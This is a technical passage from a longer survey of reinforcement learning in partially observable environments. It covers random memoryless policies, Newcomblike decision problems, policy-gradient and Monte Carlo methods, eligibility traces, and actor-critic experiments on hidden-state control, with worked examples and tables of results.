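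The fixed behaviour policy rules out the feedback that causes oscillation, and Q-learning converges under this assumption even without regularisation. The theorem therefore does not show that regularisation would stabilise a learner that acts on its own changing estimates. Regularisation does make the final policy random, which allows it to outperform every deterministic memoryless policy on some tasks.

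That policy can still be poor, as the two-state task shows. Suppose R = 1, β = 1 and the behaviour policy takes A 90% of the time. The estimate for B converges to 1.6 above the estimate for A, so the learned policy takes B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.6)), or about 83%. That policy would earn −0.44 per step. If the behaviour policy had taken each action half the time, the learned policy would have too, and it would have earned zero. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that convergence to the best policy is not guaranteed and depends largely on how the learner explores.

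### When rewards depend on the policy

In the averaged MDP, the reward for an action depends on how often the learner takes it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies environments that have this property directly. In a Newcomblike decision process, rewards and transitions depend on the state, the action and the learner's policy. In one of the paper's examples, other drivers may cut off a self-driving car more often once they know it always drives carefully, even if careful driving worked well on occasional trial days.

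Their simplest example, Death in Damascus, has the same structure as the two-state task. A traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to each city with the probability that the traveller's policy assigns to it. Avoiding Death is worth 10 and meeting Death is worth 0. If the traveller chooses Damascus with probability p, Damascus is worth 10(1 − p) on average and Aleppo 10p. These are the average rewards for A and B in the two-state task with R = 5, with 5 added to each.

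Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected value, given that the learner follows that policy. This extends self-consistency to random policies. They proved that if a value-based learner's policy converges, the limit must be ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. The result assumes that the learner becomes greedy in the limit and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. The reasoning is the same as for self-consistent policies.

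In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy learner that keeps exploring cannot converge, because it never gives the two cities equal probability. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, the only ratifiable policy is to choose Aleppo two thirds of the time. In experiments, softmax learners reliably converged to this policy if their temperature fell slowly enough.

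If rewards and transitions depend continuously on the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists. The proof uses Kakutani's theorem, a version of Brouwer's theorem that allows several outputs for one input, so it covers ties, where a greedy learner may choose any mixture of the best actions.

The best policy may not be ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either one closed box or both it and a second box containing a small sum. A predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if the player's policy is to leave the second box alone. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, if the player takes only the closed box with probability p, doing so is worth 10p on average, while taking both is worth 10p + 5. Taking both always looks better by 5, but a player who always takes both earns 5, compared with 10 for a player who always takes only the closed box.

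Young and Sutton's example with swapped rewards works the same way, because the worse path looks better by 1 whatever the learner does. The averaged MDP of the four-state loop is also Newcomblike, because its reward at the end observation depends on the policy. Its best policy, always taking action 0, is not ratifiable, and the only ratifiable policy is the 35% mixture. A softmax learner whose temperature falls to zero therefore cannot converge to the best policy in that averaged MDP. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' results as a reason to evaluate whole policies more directly, instead of only learning action values.

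Bell and colleagues also found a problem in which softmax cannot converge if its temperature falls to zero. Their Repellor Problem has three actions, and the only ratifiable policy takes each of them a third of the time. Near that policy, the expected reward for an action is roughly five times its own probability plus the probability of the next action in a cycle. Taking an action slightly more often therefore raises its expected reward, whereas in the two-state task it lowers it. This pushes the learner away from the only policy it could settle on.

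The proof relies on the policy becoming ever more sensitive to differences between estimates as the temperature falls, and Perkins and Precup's limit on c rules out such growing sensitivity. At any fixed positive temperature, the Repellor Problem still has a softmax fixed point.

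## Why the best memoryless policy can be random

A learner that observes the full state never needs to randomise. In any state, the value of a mixture of actions is an average of the actions' values, so the best single action does at least as well. If some of the state is hidden, changing the mixture also changes which hidden states the learner ends up in. This is why an even mixture does better than either deterministic policy in the two-state task.

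### What each kind of policy earns in the two-state task

The table gives the returns for R = 1 and γ = 0.9. Unless a learner sees the state or picks actions at random, its return depends on whether its first action suits the starting state.

| Policy | Return with a lucky start | Return with an unlucky start |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state and takes the rewarded action | 10 | 10 |
| Alternates between A and B | 10 | 8 |
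| Takes A or B with equal probability | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes the same action | −8 | −10 |

A learner that always repeats one action earns at most +1 on the first step and −1 on every later step, so its return is at most 1 − 9 = −8. A learner that alternates actions may lose 1 on the first step but then earns +1 on every later step, so its return is at least −1 + 9 = 8.

The gaps between these returns grow in proportion to R. Singh and colleagues used this in 1994 to prove that, in POMDPs, the best random memoryless policy can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one, yet arbitrarily worse than the best policy for a learner that sees the state. They also proved that a policy that changes over time can be better than any memoryless policy that stays the same.

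The advantage of randomising over a deterministic policy that happens to earn +R on its first step is R(2γ − 1)/(1 − γ), which is positive only if γ is above 1/2. If γ is below 1/2, the first +R outweighs all the later discounted losses.

Researchers had used random policies mainly to explore while learning a deterministic one. Singh and colleagues pointed out that game theorists already used random policies as final solutions. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's choice is hidden state, so the best strategy is often random.

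### What "best" means when the state is hidden

In an MDP, an optimal policy maximises the value of every state at once. Singh and colleagues showed that with hidden state, there may be no memoryless policy that maximises the value of every state, or even of every observation, at once.

Their example has four states, three observations and a single choice, and it can be set up as follows. At observation 1, action A pays 100 and leads to state 2a, while action B pays −100 and leads to state 2b. States 2a and 2b look the same. The next step pays −100 from 2a and 100 from 2b, and leads to observation 3, from which the learner returns to observation 1 without reward. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

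| Policy | Value of observation 1 | Value of observation 2 | Value of observation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 36.9 | −70.1 | 33.2 |
| Always B | −36.9 | 70.1 | −33.2 |

Action A is better for a learner that starts at observation 1, and B is better for one that starts at observation 2. The learner makes no choice at observation 2, but its policy at observation 1 determines which state it is usually in when it gets there.

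One way to settle the conflict is to weight each observation's value by how often it occurs. Let d(s) be the long-run fraction of time spent in state s, and let r̄ be the average reward per step. The value of a state is its average reward plus γ times the value of the next state. If we average this equation over all states using the weights d(s), the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so

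Σ d(s)V(s) = r̄ + γ Σ d(s)V(s)

and the weighted sum equals r̄/(1 − γ). Maximising it is therefore the same as maximising the average reward per step, whatever the discount factor. In the example, each observation occurs a third of the time and the three values in each row add up to zero. Always taking A and always taking B are equally good by this measure, since each earns 100 and loses 100 on every trip.

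Singh and colleagues recommended average reward as the criterion for problems with hidden state. They acknowledged that their definition of an optimal policy was somewhat arbitrary, because it considered only policies that don't change over time, and the only reason for that restriction was to save computation.

### A mixture of two to one

The best mixture is not always an even one. In the three-state task from Perkins, two different actions pay 1, taking action 1 twice pays 0.5, and taking action 0 twice pays nothing. If the learner takes action 1 with probability q each time, its average payoff is

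2q(1 − q) + 0.5q² = 2q − 1.5q²

This is highest at q = 2/3, where it equals 0.667. The best deterministic policy, always taking action 1, earns 0.5. The exact probability matters fairly little, since every q between 1/3 and 1 earns more than 0.5, and an even mixture earns 0.625. A learner that could tell its first choice from its second would earn 1.

An ε-greedy learner could produce this mixture if ε were 1/3, but it does not adjust ε based on its estimates, and it would use the same ε at observations where one action is clearly better.

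The value estimates don't show how often the learner should take each action. Suppose the learner averages the payoffs that follow each action, counting an episode twice if the action occurs twice. The averages are q for action 0 and 1 − q/2 for action 1. At q = 2/3 both equal 0.667, so the table doesn't indicate that the learner should take one action twice as often as the other. Greedy choice discards this mixture even if the learner starts with it. In Young and Sutton's oscillating example, one round of evaluation followed by a greedy step turns any random starting policy into a deterministic one. Softmax can keep a learner close to a tie, but the four-state loop showed that the policy at a tie may be bad.

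### Why switching back and forth is no substitute

A chattering learner might take A half the time and B half the time over a long run, which looks like the best random policy for the two-state task. But the return also depends on the order of the actions. Suppose the learner takes A for n steps, then B for n steps, and so on. The first step of each block earns +1 and the others earn −1, so the average reward per step is 2/n − 1:

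| Pattern | Share of A | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Switches every step | 50% | 1 |
| Chooses at random every step | 50% | 0 |
| Switches every 10 steps | 50% | −0.8 |
| Switches every 1,000 steps | 50% | −0.998 |

The same thing happens in the three-state task. With ε = 0.1, a learner earns 0.585 per episode while it favours action 1 and 0.185 while it favours action 0. If it favours action 1 in about 71% of episodes, it takes action 1 two thirds of the time across all episodes but earns only 0.468 per episode. The best random policy earns more because it makes its two choices in an episode independently, while the learner usually makes the same choice twice.

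*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing these two ways of combining policies. One can toss a coin once and follow the chosen policy throughout, or toss a new coin before every action. The paper proves that a policy with access to the full history can reproduce the results of the single toss. In the two-state task, for example, it could choose its first action at random and then repeat it. A memoryless policy cannot do this because it has no record of its first action.

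### Searching for a random policy directly

A learner can find a random policy by adjusting the action probabilities themselves. Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, published in 1995, gave a method that still uses action values but takes small steps where Q-learning would switch outright. The learner needs to know only which observations and actions exist. The method works as follows:

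1. Follow the current policy and keep a running estimate of the average reward per step.
2. Whenever the learner takes action a at observation X, start adding up the later rewards, each minus the average reward. Average these sums over all such occasions to get Q(X, a).
3. Compute V(X), the average of Q(X, a) over the actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities.
4. At each observation, find the action with the highest Q(X, a). Multiply all the action probabilities by 1 − δ, where δ is a small number, and add δ to the probability of that action.
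5. Repeat until no action has a higher value than V(X) at any observation.

The sums in step 2 overlap because the same later rewards count towards many earlier visits, and adding everything up does not give a stable average. Jaakkola and colleagues therefore discounted later rewards by a factor that approaches 1 as data accumulates. One suitable factor after K visits is 1 − K^(−1/4), which is 0.5 after 16 visits and 0.9 after 10,000.

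They proved that one round of the method changes the average reward by

δ Σ P(X)[max_a Q(X, a) − V(X)] + terms of order δ²

where P(X) is how often observation X occurs under the current policy. An exact formula would need the occupancy weights under the new policy, which the learner doesn't know. But a small step changes those weights by only a small amount, and the resulting error is proportional to δ².

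In the two-state task, the prediction quickly fails as the steps get larger. Suppose the learner takes A 90% of the time, which averages a reward of −0.64 per step. Taking B instead of A raises the average reward on the current step by 1.6, from −0.8 to 0.8. It also leaves the learner in the first state, where its usual action A is rewarded, so the average reward on the next step also rises by 1.6. Q(B) is therefore 3.2 above Q(A) and 0.9 × 3.2 = 2.88 above V, so the formula predicts a gain of 2.88δ.

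| δ | New probability of A | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.891 | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.288 | 0.256 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.44 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.88 | −0.36 |

A greedy switch corresponds to δ = 1, and it overshoots the even mixture so far that the learner ends up worse off.

### Four experiments

Jaakkola and colleagues did not test their method. Williams and Singh tested a version of it in 1998, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*. Their version updated the policy after every step and gradually gave old experience less weight. It also gave every action a probability of at least 0.02 so that the learner kept exploring.

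| Task | Best deterministic memoryless policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-state task, reward per step | −1 | Close to 0 |
| Scissors-paper-stone-glass-water, reward per round | −1 | Close to 0 |
| Grid world, reward per step | 0.024 | 0.047 |
| Job queue, share of jobs placed | 87% | 95% |

In the two-state task, the learner started by taking B 90% of the time and moved to an almost even mixture. The second task extends scissors-paper-stone to five options. The hidden state is the record of the learner's past choices, which the simulated opponent uses to pick the best reply. The optimal strategy is to play stone and water a third of the time each and the other three options a ninth of the time each. After 50,000 rounds, every learned probability was within 0.01 of these values.

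The job queue partly shows why randomness can help in a more practical setting. Jobs of three types arrive, and the learner assigns each to one of three servers without seeing how busy they are. Each server handles one type faster than the others. The best deterministic policy always uses the fastest server for the job, but half of all jobs are the first type, so their server fills up and turns some away. The learned policy sent about a quarter of these jobs to the server for the rarest type.

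These results come from single runs, though Williams and Singh reported that repeated runs looked similar. In the grid world, a method with memory earned 0.12 per step, so the random policy recovered only part of the reward lost to the missing information.

### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of a policy directly instead of learning a table of action values. They estimate how the average reward would change with each parameter, then move the parameters in the direction that increases it. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2025; originally from 2000) describes such an algorithm, which learns from one continuous run of experience and needs no knowledge of the hidden state.

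After each step, the algorithm credits the reward to recent actions, with less credit for older ones. A parameter β, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the credit fades. A value close to 1 makes the estimated gradient more accurate on average but also noisier.

In the two-state task, suppose one parameter θ sets the probability of A through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The average estimate of the gradient is then

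2(1 + β)p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

An action affects the reward on its own step and on the next one, and β determines how much of the effect on the next step the estimate includes. With β = 0 the estimate is half the true gradient, and it approaches the true gradient as β approaches 1. The estimate always has the right sign here, so with a small enough step size the learner moves towards p = 1/2 from either side.

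A good policy is guaranteed to be stable only if the learner uses actual rewards. According to Young and Sutton, Pendrith and McGarity showed in 1998 that the best policy the learner can represent is always a fixed point of policy-gradient learning with complete returns, but not always when the gradient comes from values learned by TD(λ). Gözel's actor-critic is an example of the second case, as it moved away from the best controller because its critic was biased.

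### Local optima and computational hardness

Improving a policy in small steps can end at one that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games* (Pendrith and McGarity, 1997) gives a simple case. The learner chooses an action at A and then another at B, where it has no record of what it did at A.

| Action at A | Action at B | Reward |
|---|---|---|
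| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

Taking action 1 both times is best, but a learner that always takes action 0 loses reward if it changes either choice alone. Slightly randomizing both choices doesn't help either, because action 1 is worthwhile at A only if the learner takes it at B more than a fifth of the time, and worthwhile at B only if the learner takes it at A more than three fifths of the time.

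Perkins (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs based on Action Values and Stochastic Optimization*, mapped the deterministic memoryless policies for an episodic version of the same grid world. With four observations and four actions, there are 4⁴ = 256 such policies. Of these, 118 never reach an exit, and 17 of those 118 cannot be improved by changing the action at a single observation. Only one policy is the best of the 256. Perkins also proved that a search method limited to deterministic policies converges with probability 1 to a policy that no single change improves by more than a chosen threshold. Because of that limit, the method could not find the mixtures above. Perkins noted that gradient methods seemed to learn much more slowly than Sarsa(λ), though the question was still open.

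Checking every policy soon becomes impractical. If the learner in Perkins's earlier version of the grid world also uses its previous observation, there are more than 4 million deterministic policies. In 1994 Littman proved that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard, even for someone who knows the POMDP completely. A method that always found the best such policy quickly could also be used to solve every problem in the class NP quickly, including many famous problems in scheduling and logic. *My Brain is Full* (2013) cites a result that even getting close to the best policy is NP-hard.

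Finding the best memoryless policy is still NP-hard when random policies are allowed. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) proves this even for a "blind" controller, which receives no observations and uses the same action probabilities at every step. The learners in the two-state and three-state tasks are also blind, and their tasks are easy only because they are so small. No learning rule can therefore be expected to find the best memoryless policy quickly in every POMDP.

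*Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that many partially observable tasks have memoryless policies that perform fairly well. But Kaelbling and colleagues point out that in their printer example, where two stretches of hallway look the same, any deterministic memoryless policy takes infinitely many steps on average because it goes the wrong way forever in one of them. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) argues that whether random policies outperform deterministic ones depends heavily on how the observations are structured.

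### Policies that change with time

Alternating between A and B earns far more than any fixed mixture, and it requires only a clock that distinguishes odd steps from even ones. Sinha and colleagues extended Q-learning in 2024 to policies of this kind, which repeat after a fixed number of steps L. Their algorithm keeps L tables and uses them in turn. When the clock is at position ℓ, it updates table ℓ towards a target from the next table:

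Qℓ(X, a) ← Qℓ(X, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Qℓ₊₁(X′, b) − Qℓ(X, a) ]

After the last table it returns to the first. They also allow X to be any summary of the past that the learner keeps.

The tables provably converge with probability 1 if the behaviour policy is fixed, repeats every L steps, and makes the process settle into a repeating cycle that keeps updating every entry. The limit solves an averaged decision problem like the one for ordinary Q-learning, except that each of the L steps has its own occupancy weights.

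This helps only if the behaviour policy also varies with the clock. In the two-state task, a learner that explores evenly at every step is equally likely to be in either state at every clock position, so its tables contain no useful difference. Suppose it instead takes A 80% of the time on odd steps and B 80% of the time on even steps. It is then in the first state on 80% of odd steps, so on odd steps A earns 0.6 on average and B earns −0.6. The figures are reversed on even steps, so the greedy policy alternates between A and B.

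Sinha and colleagues tested the algorithm with L = 2 on their task with six states and two observations, where the best deterministic memoryless policy has a return of 2.633. The best deterministic policy of period 2 has a return of 6.793. What the algorithm learned depended on how it explored:

| Behaviour policy | Return of the learned policy |
|---|---|
| Varies with the clock, well timed | 6.793 |
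| Picks actions evenly at every step | 1.064 |
| Varies with the clock, with the timing reversed | 0.532 |

Even exploration produced the same 1.064 as ordinary Q-learning, and badly timed exploration was worse than that.

Time can also be more useful than randomness. In another of their tasks, the states form an endless line, and the learner observes only whether its position is odd or even. The right action earns +1 and moves it forward, while the wrong one costs 1 and sends it back to the start. A learner that knows its position has a return of 10, and the best deterministic memoryless policy has 4.022. A search over random memoryless policies found almost no improvement, but policies that vary with time did much better:

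| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best return | 4.022 | 4.022 | 7.479 | 6.184 | 8.810 | 7.479 | 9.340 |

A longer period is not always better. A policy with period 3 also repeats every 6 steps, so the best policy with period 6 must do at least as well as the best with period 3, but the best with period 4 may do worse. Learning may not find these best policies. A longer period L also takes longer to learn, because it needs more tables and each is updated only once every L steps.

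In a third task, a signal at the start of a corridor shows whether the goal will be up or down at the far end. The corridor has 2n identical-looking cells, so a learner that relies on recent observations needs a window longer than 2n steps. A policy with period 3 succeeds at any corridor length. It sets off at once after one signal and waits a step after the other, then moves forward on two of every three steps. The signal therefore determines the point in its three-step cycle at which the policy reaches the end, and it goes up at one point and down at the other.

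The convergence theorem does not cover ε-greedy learners, but the two-state task is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose an ε-greedy learner with two tables prefers A on odd steps and B on even steps, with ε = 0.1. It takes B on 90% of even steps, so it is in the first state on 90% of odd steps. Over all odd steps, A therefore averages 0.8 and B averages −0.8. On even steps these averages are reversed. The action the learner already prefers has the higher value in each table, so the policy is self-consistent. It earns 0.64 per step, compared with −0.64 for preferring either action with a single table.

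## Counting more real reward before trusting an estimate

A learner can change what it learns from without changing how it chooses actions. In Whitehead and Ballard's row of eight states, the learner goes wrong in the fourth state because its one-step targets depend on the merged estimate for the third and sixth states. It could instead wait until it reaches the goal and learn from the discounted reward it received. Moving only right from the fourth state takes four moves, for a return of 5,000 × 0.8³ = 2,560. Moving left first takes at least six, for a return of at most 5,000 × 0.8⁵ = 1,638. Neither return depends on the merged estimate, so moving right looks better however that estimate changes.

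In Crook's tests on this row, Sarsa(λ) and a version of Q-learning that also uses λ, both with λ = 0.9, had the optimal policy in all 100 runs after 1,000 steps. One-step Q-learning and one-step Sarsa each settled on it in just over 65 of 100 runs, after exploration had stopped. When ε stayed at 0.01, the number of one-step Q-learning runs with the optimal policy kept rising and falling.

### How an aliased value reaches earlier decisions

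An intermediate λ reduces the influence of an aliased estimate without removing it. Pendrith and McGarity constructed a task that shows how high λ may need to be. Each episode starts at A or B with equal probability. At A, the learner can stop for a fixed reward or continue to C. From B it always goes to C. The episode then ends with a reward of 1 if it started at A and 0 if it started at B, but the learner at C has no record of where it started.

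Suppose there is no discounting and the reward for stopping is 0.8. Continuing from A always earns 1, so it is the better choice. If the learner continues from A with probability p, a fraction p/(1 + p) of its visits to C come from A, and its estimate for C converges to that fraction. Its estimate for continuing is then

λ × 1 + (1 − λ) × p/(1 + p)

| Usual behaviour at A | Estimate for C | λ needed for continuing to look better |
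|---|---|---|
| Continues 90% of the time | 0.474 | Above 0.62 |
| Stops 90% of the time | 0.091 | Above 0.78 |

If λ is below 0.62, the learner ends up stopping even if it starts with the best policy. Between 0.62 and 0.78, it keeps whichever policy it already has, and above 0.78 it learns to continue. These thresholds depend on the rewards. If stopping pays 0.99, λ has to exceed about 0.989 to guarantee that the learner continues. For any λ below 1, some reward for stopping makes the best policy unstable.

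Using a fixed number of real rewards has the same weakness. In Pendrith and McGarity's earlier task, the learner chooses an action at A and then at B, and the reward depends on both choices. Both actions at A lead to the same observation, so one-step Q-learning gives them the same value. Pendrith and McGarity argue that the learner will therefore pick them about equally often. At B, action 0 then earns an average reward of 0.5 and action 1 earns an average of 0, so the learner abandons the best policy, which takes action 1 both times. Targets with n real rewards fail in the same way if n − 1 extra states separate A from B.

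### When the best policy is stable

Complete returns remove this error. Pendrith and McGarity proved that the best memoryless policy is stable if the learner uses undiscounted returns, measured from the first visit to each observation in an episode. Suppose two policies differ only in the action they take at observation X. Their expected returns per episode, J and J′, then satisfy

J′ − J = P(X) [V′(X) − V(X)]

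P(X) is the probability that an episode reaches X. V(X) and V′(X) are the average returns from the first visit to X onwards under the two policies. The policies behave identically until that visit, so they reach X equally often and with the same mix of hidden states. Any change that increases the value at X therefore increases the average return of the whole episode. No such change exists if the policy is already the best one.

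Discounting breaks this link when the learner can reach X at different times. In another of Pendrith and McGarity's examples, half the episodes reach the choice after two steps and half after one. These rewards fit their conditions for γ = 0.9:

| Action | Reward after two steps | Reward after one step | Average at the choice | Average discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1 | 1.025 | 0.875 |
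| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |

The learner compares the averages at the choice and prefers action 0. But action 1 gives the higher return measured from the start of the episode, because more of its reward comes in episodes that reach the choice sooner.

The equation also assumes that the second policy takes its new action every time it observes X. An ordinary learner explores an action once and then returns to its usual policy, which is why ε-greedy learners cannot settle at any λ, including 1, in the three-state task described earlier. Complete returns can strengthen the oscillation. In the two-state task with R = 1 and γ = 0.9, a learner that takes A 90% of the time values B 1.6 above A if it uses one-step Sarsa. The gap grows to 3.04 with complete returns, because a single B also moves the learner to the state where its next A earns a reward.

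Crook describes a maze in which two squares look the same and the goal lies to the north. Going north takes nine moves from one square and two from the other. If the learner tries going south once and then resumes its usual policy, it needs five moves from the first square and four from the second. South therefore averages 4.5 moves and north 5.5, so south can look better. But a learner that always went south would never reach the goal from either square.

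To test the effect, Crook took ten optimal policies for the larger maze, where the best memoryless policy needs 416 moves in total. He continued training each one 20 times with undiscounted complete returns. One group of runs used exploring starts, a textbook method that begins each episode in a random state with a random action and then follows the current policy. Many of these policies stopped being optimal and could no longer reach the goal from some squares. In a second group, the learner repeated the exploratory action whenever it saw the same observation again. All 200 of those policies remained optimal throughout the 250,000 steps.

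### Trying out a whole policy

Perkins built this kind of consistent exploration into a learning algorithm in 2002. It estimates the redefined action value mentioned earlier, in which discounting runs from the start of the episode, so the problem with late arrivals disappears too. Perkins called the algorithm MCESP, for Monte Carlo Exploring Starts for POMDPs. It works as follows:

1. Choose an observation X and an action a to try.
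2. For one whole episode, follow the current policy except at X, where the learner always takes a.
3. Add up the rewards after the first occurrence of X, discounted from the start of the episode, and move Q(X, a) towards the total.
4. If another action's estimate now exceeds that of the current action by more than a chosen threshold, adopt it and restart the schedule of learning rates.

Because the self-consistent policies are now the locally optimal ones, the learner has no reason to leave one, however poor it is. Perkins tested this in a grid world with 11 open squares. One exit gives a reward of +1, another gives −1, and every other move gives −0.04. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. The learner observes only whether the squares to its left and right are open. The best deterministic memoryless policy is worth about 0.30, while policies that never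 reach an exit are worth −4.

| Learner | Runs out of 1,000 that ended at a bad local optimum |
|---|---|
| MCESP, switching only on strong statistical evidence | 68 |
| MCESP, discarding old estimates after each switch | 29 |
| MCESP, keeping part of the old estimates | 5 |
| Sarsa(λ) with λ = 0.9 | 0 |

The most cautious version never switched to a worse policy, but it got stuck most often. This suggests that some mistaken switches are useful because they let the learner escape. Perkins proposed deliberately allowing occasional moves to policies that looked worse, as the optimisation method simulated annealing does.

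Sarsa(λ) has no comparable guarantee, yet every run reached the best policy within about 200,000 steps. Perkins got this result only after spending about two days trying different values of λ, learning rates and kinds of eligibility trace, and then copying the exact design that Loch and Singh had published in 1998. Sarsa(λ) turned out to be very sensitive to how it chose its exploratory actions.

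### How well Sarsa(λ) works in mazes

Perkins described Loch and Singh's results with λ = 0.9 as the best reported on a variety of partially observable problems for learners without a model of the environment. Loch and Singh had suggested that Sarsa(λ) might be hard to beat wherever a good memoryless policy exists. Crook repeated their comparison in the larger maze, reducing exploration to zero over the first 200,000 of a million steps. The table shows how 100 runs of each algorithm ended.

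| Algorithm | Best memoryless policy (416 moves) | Reaches the goal, but takes longer | Fails from some squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0 | 81 | 19 |
| Sarsa | 0 | 64 | 36 |
| Q-learning with λ = 0.9 | 48 | 22 | 30 |
| Sarsa(λ) with λ = 0.9 | 80 | 0 | 20 |

Sarsa(λ) failed about as often as one-step Q-learning here, but it found better policies. Successful policies averaged 487 moves for one-step Q-learning and 457 for one-step Sarsa.

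In another experiment, Crook used a learning rate of 0.05 and reduced exploration to zero over 500,000 steps. Q-learning found a policy that reached the goal from every square in 59 of 100 runs, and Sarsa did so in 34. With a learning rate of 0.02, neither found one in any run. Sarsa(λ) did much better with the same exploration schedule, and its successful policies took an average of 416.7 moves, close to the minimum of 416.

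Longer returns therefore help a lot in this maze. But these counts are of final policies after exploration had ended, and ending exploration can itself stop a learner from switching, so they don't show that λ = 0.9 would prevent chattering in a learner that keeps exploring. Q-learning with λ was still unstable at the end. About 12% of its policies, on average, switched between reaching the goal by a longer route and some other outcome from one checkpoint to the next.

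### Why a critic can overreact to hidden state

Bootstrapping can also lead a learner to settle smoothly on a bad policy, which is a different failure from chattering. This is what happened to the actor-critic that Gözel studied. In Gözel's standard setting, the observed quantity v and the hidden quantity z change as follows:

dv/dt = z + u

dz/dt = −z − 0.3v + random noise

The learner reads v every 0.05 units of time and holds the control u = −kv, plus exploration noise, until the next reading. The running cost, v² + u², averages 0.1989 for the ideal controller with memory, 0.2196 for the best memoryless controller (k = 1.65) and 0.2964 at the learner's resting point (k = 24.79). These averages give the policy-class gap of 10.4% and the learning gap of 35% mentioned earlier.

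The critic predicts future cost as a constant plus θv², where θ measures how sharply the predicted cost curves upwards as v moves away from zero. The true value functions are also quadratic, so the error doesn't come from using too simple a function. A one-step critic judges how long a large v will last from the correlation r between one reading and the next. If v shrank by a factor r at every step, v² would shrink by r², and adding up all the discounted future costs would give

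θ = 0.05(1 + k²) / (1 − βr²)

Here β = 0.9975 is the discount factor per step.

At the best k, the control alone would shrink v by about 8% per step, but z keeps pushing v away from zero. Once the system settles, the average size of v no longer changes, so the push and the control almost cancel. The correlation between readings is then about 0.9957, the denominator is only about 0.011, and θ is 16.7. Gözel puts the true figure at 1.11, using the approximation (1 + k²)/(2k + 0.05), where 2k is the rate at which control alone would reduce v².

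The push from z fades over about 20 steps, but the one-step critic extrapolates as if v would persist much longer. The actor therefore keeps increasing k until the penalty for such strong control balances the overestimated benefit of reducing v.

Where this happens has little to do with the best controller. If readings are frequent, Gözel showed that χ, which is k multiplied by the time between readings, depends on a single ratio σ, the variance of the exploration noise divided by that of the hidden disturbance:

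σχ²(σ + 2 − χ) = (2 − χ)²

For σ = 0.3, χ is 1.29, which gives k = 25.8, close to the exact value of 24.79. Reading v twice as often roughly doubles the resting value of k, and more exploration lowers it.

At such a high k, the controller cancels the disturbance almost exactly, and nearly all the cost comes from the control needed to do so. The cost therefore approaches the disturbance's average squared size, 0.3. Gözel tried five disturbances that had the same correlations over time but different distributions. The resting k ranged from 8.75 to 29.88, while the cost stayed within 7% of 0.3.

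### How far the learner has to look ahead

Raising λ moves the resting point towards the best controller, but most of the improvement comes in a very narrow range:

| λ | Cost at the resting point | Excess over the best memoryless controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2964 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.2921 | 33% |
| 0.984 | 0.2699 | 23% |
| 0.99 | 0.2229 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.2198 | 0.1% |

What matters is how long the target counts real costs before an estimate takes over. This averages 0.05/(1 − βλ), which is about 1 unit of time at λ = 0.95 and 4 units at λ = 0.99. The hidden variable's influence also lasts about 1 unit, so at λ = 0.95 the estimate still takes over before enough of that influence has faded. In the settings that Gözel tested, the excess cost fell to half when the target counted real costs for between 1.9 and 3.4 times as long as the influence lasted.

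So no value of λ is safe in every environment. At λ = 0.97, the excess is 29.6% in the standard setting but only 3.9% if the hidden variable fades twice as fast. Gözel's matching rule is a rough guide based on numerical results, and using it requires some idea of how long the hidden influence lasts.

Even as λ approaches 1, the learner settles at a k of about 1.55 instead of the best value, 1.65, because it learns from discounted costs while Gözel judges it by average cost. Discounting five times more slowly reduces this difference from 6.1% to 1.2%.

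### The deep learning experiments

Gözel then tested the predictions with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method for neural networks. Some agents received only the current reading of v, while others received the last 32 readings, which contain information about z. Each setting had five runs of 10 million steps. The table gives the median cost.

| λ | Current reading only | Last 32 readings |
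|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3175 | 0.3165 |
| 0.99 | 0.2338 | 0.2265 |

Changing λ had a large effect, but adding past readings made almost no difference. No run beat the best memoryless controller's 0.2196, although the agents with 32 readings had enough information to do so. When Gözel gave the same algorithm the full state, it found the known optimum.

This is some evidence that a learner may not use past observations even when its input includes them. But in an earlier implementation by Gözel, agents with 32 readings did reach the cost of the best memoryless controller after 4 million steps at λ = 0.9. The two implementations differed in several ways, and Gözel did not determine which difference mattered.

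Gözel had suspected that the failure at λ = 0.9 came instead from PPO's exploration noise, which PPO normally learns to adjust and which shrank late in training. Before the next runs, Gözel predicted in writing that agents with the noise variance fixed at 0.09 would keep a good controller. None of the five did, and their final costs were between 0.344 and 0.360. Reducing the learning rate to a quarter did not help any of five further runs. With the same fixed noise and λ = 0.99, four out of five runs kept a good controller.

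A second set of predictions also failed. Gözel expected sustained high values of k to be more common with less exploration, appearing in at least four of five runs at the lowest variance and at most one at the highest. The actual counts, from lowest to highest variance, were 2, 3, 2 and 2. Gözel reports writing these predictions down in advance, but the public code repository contains only a final snapshot, so readers cannot check this.

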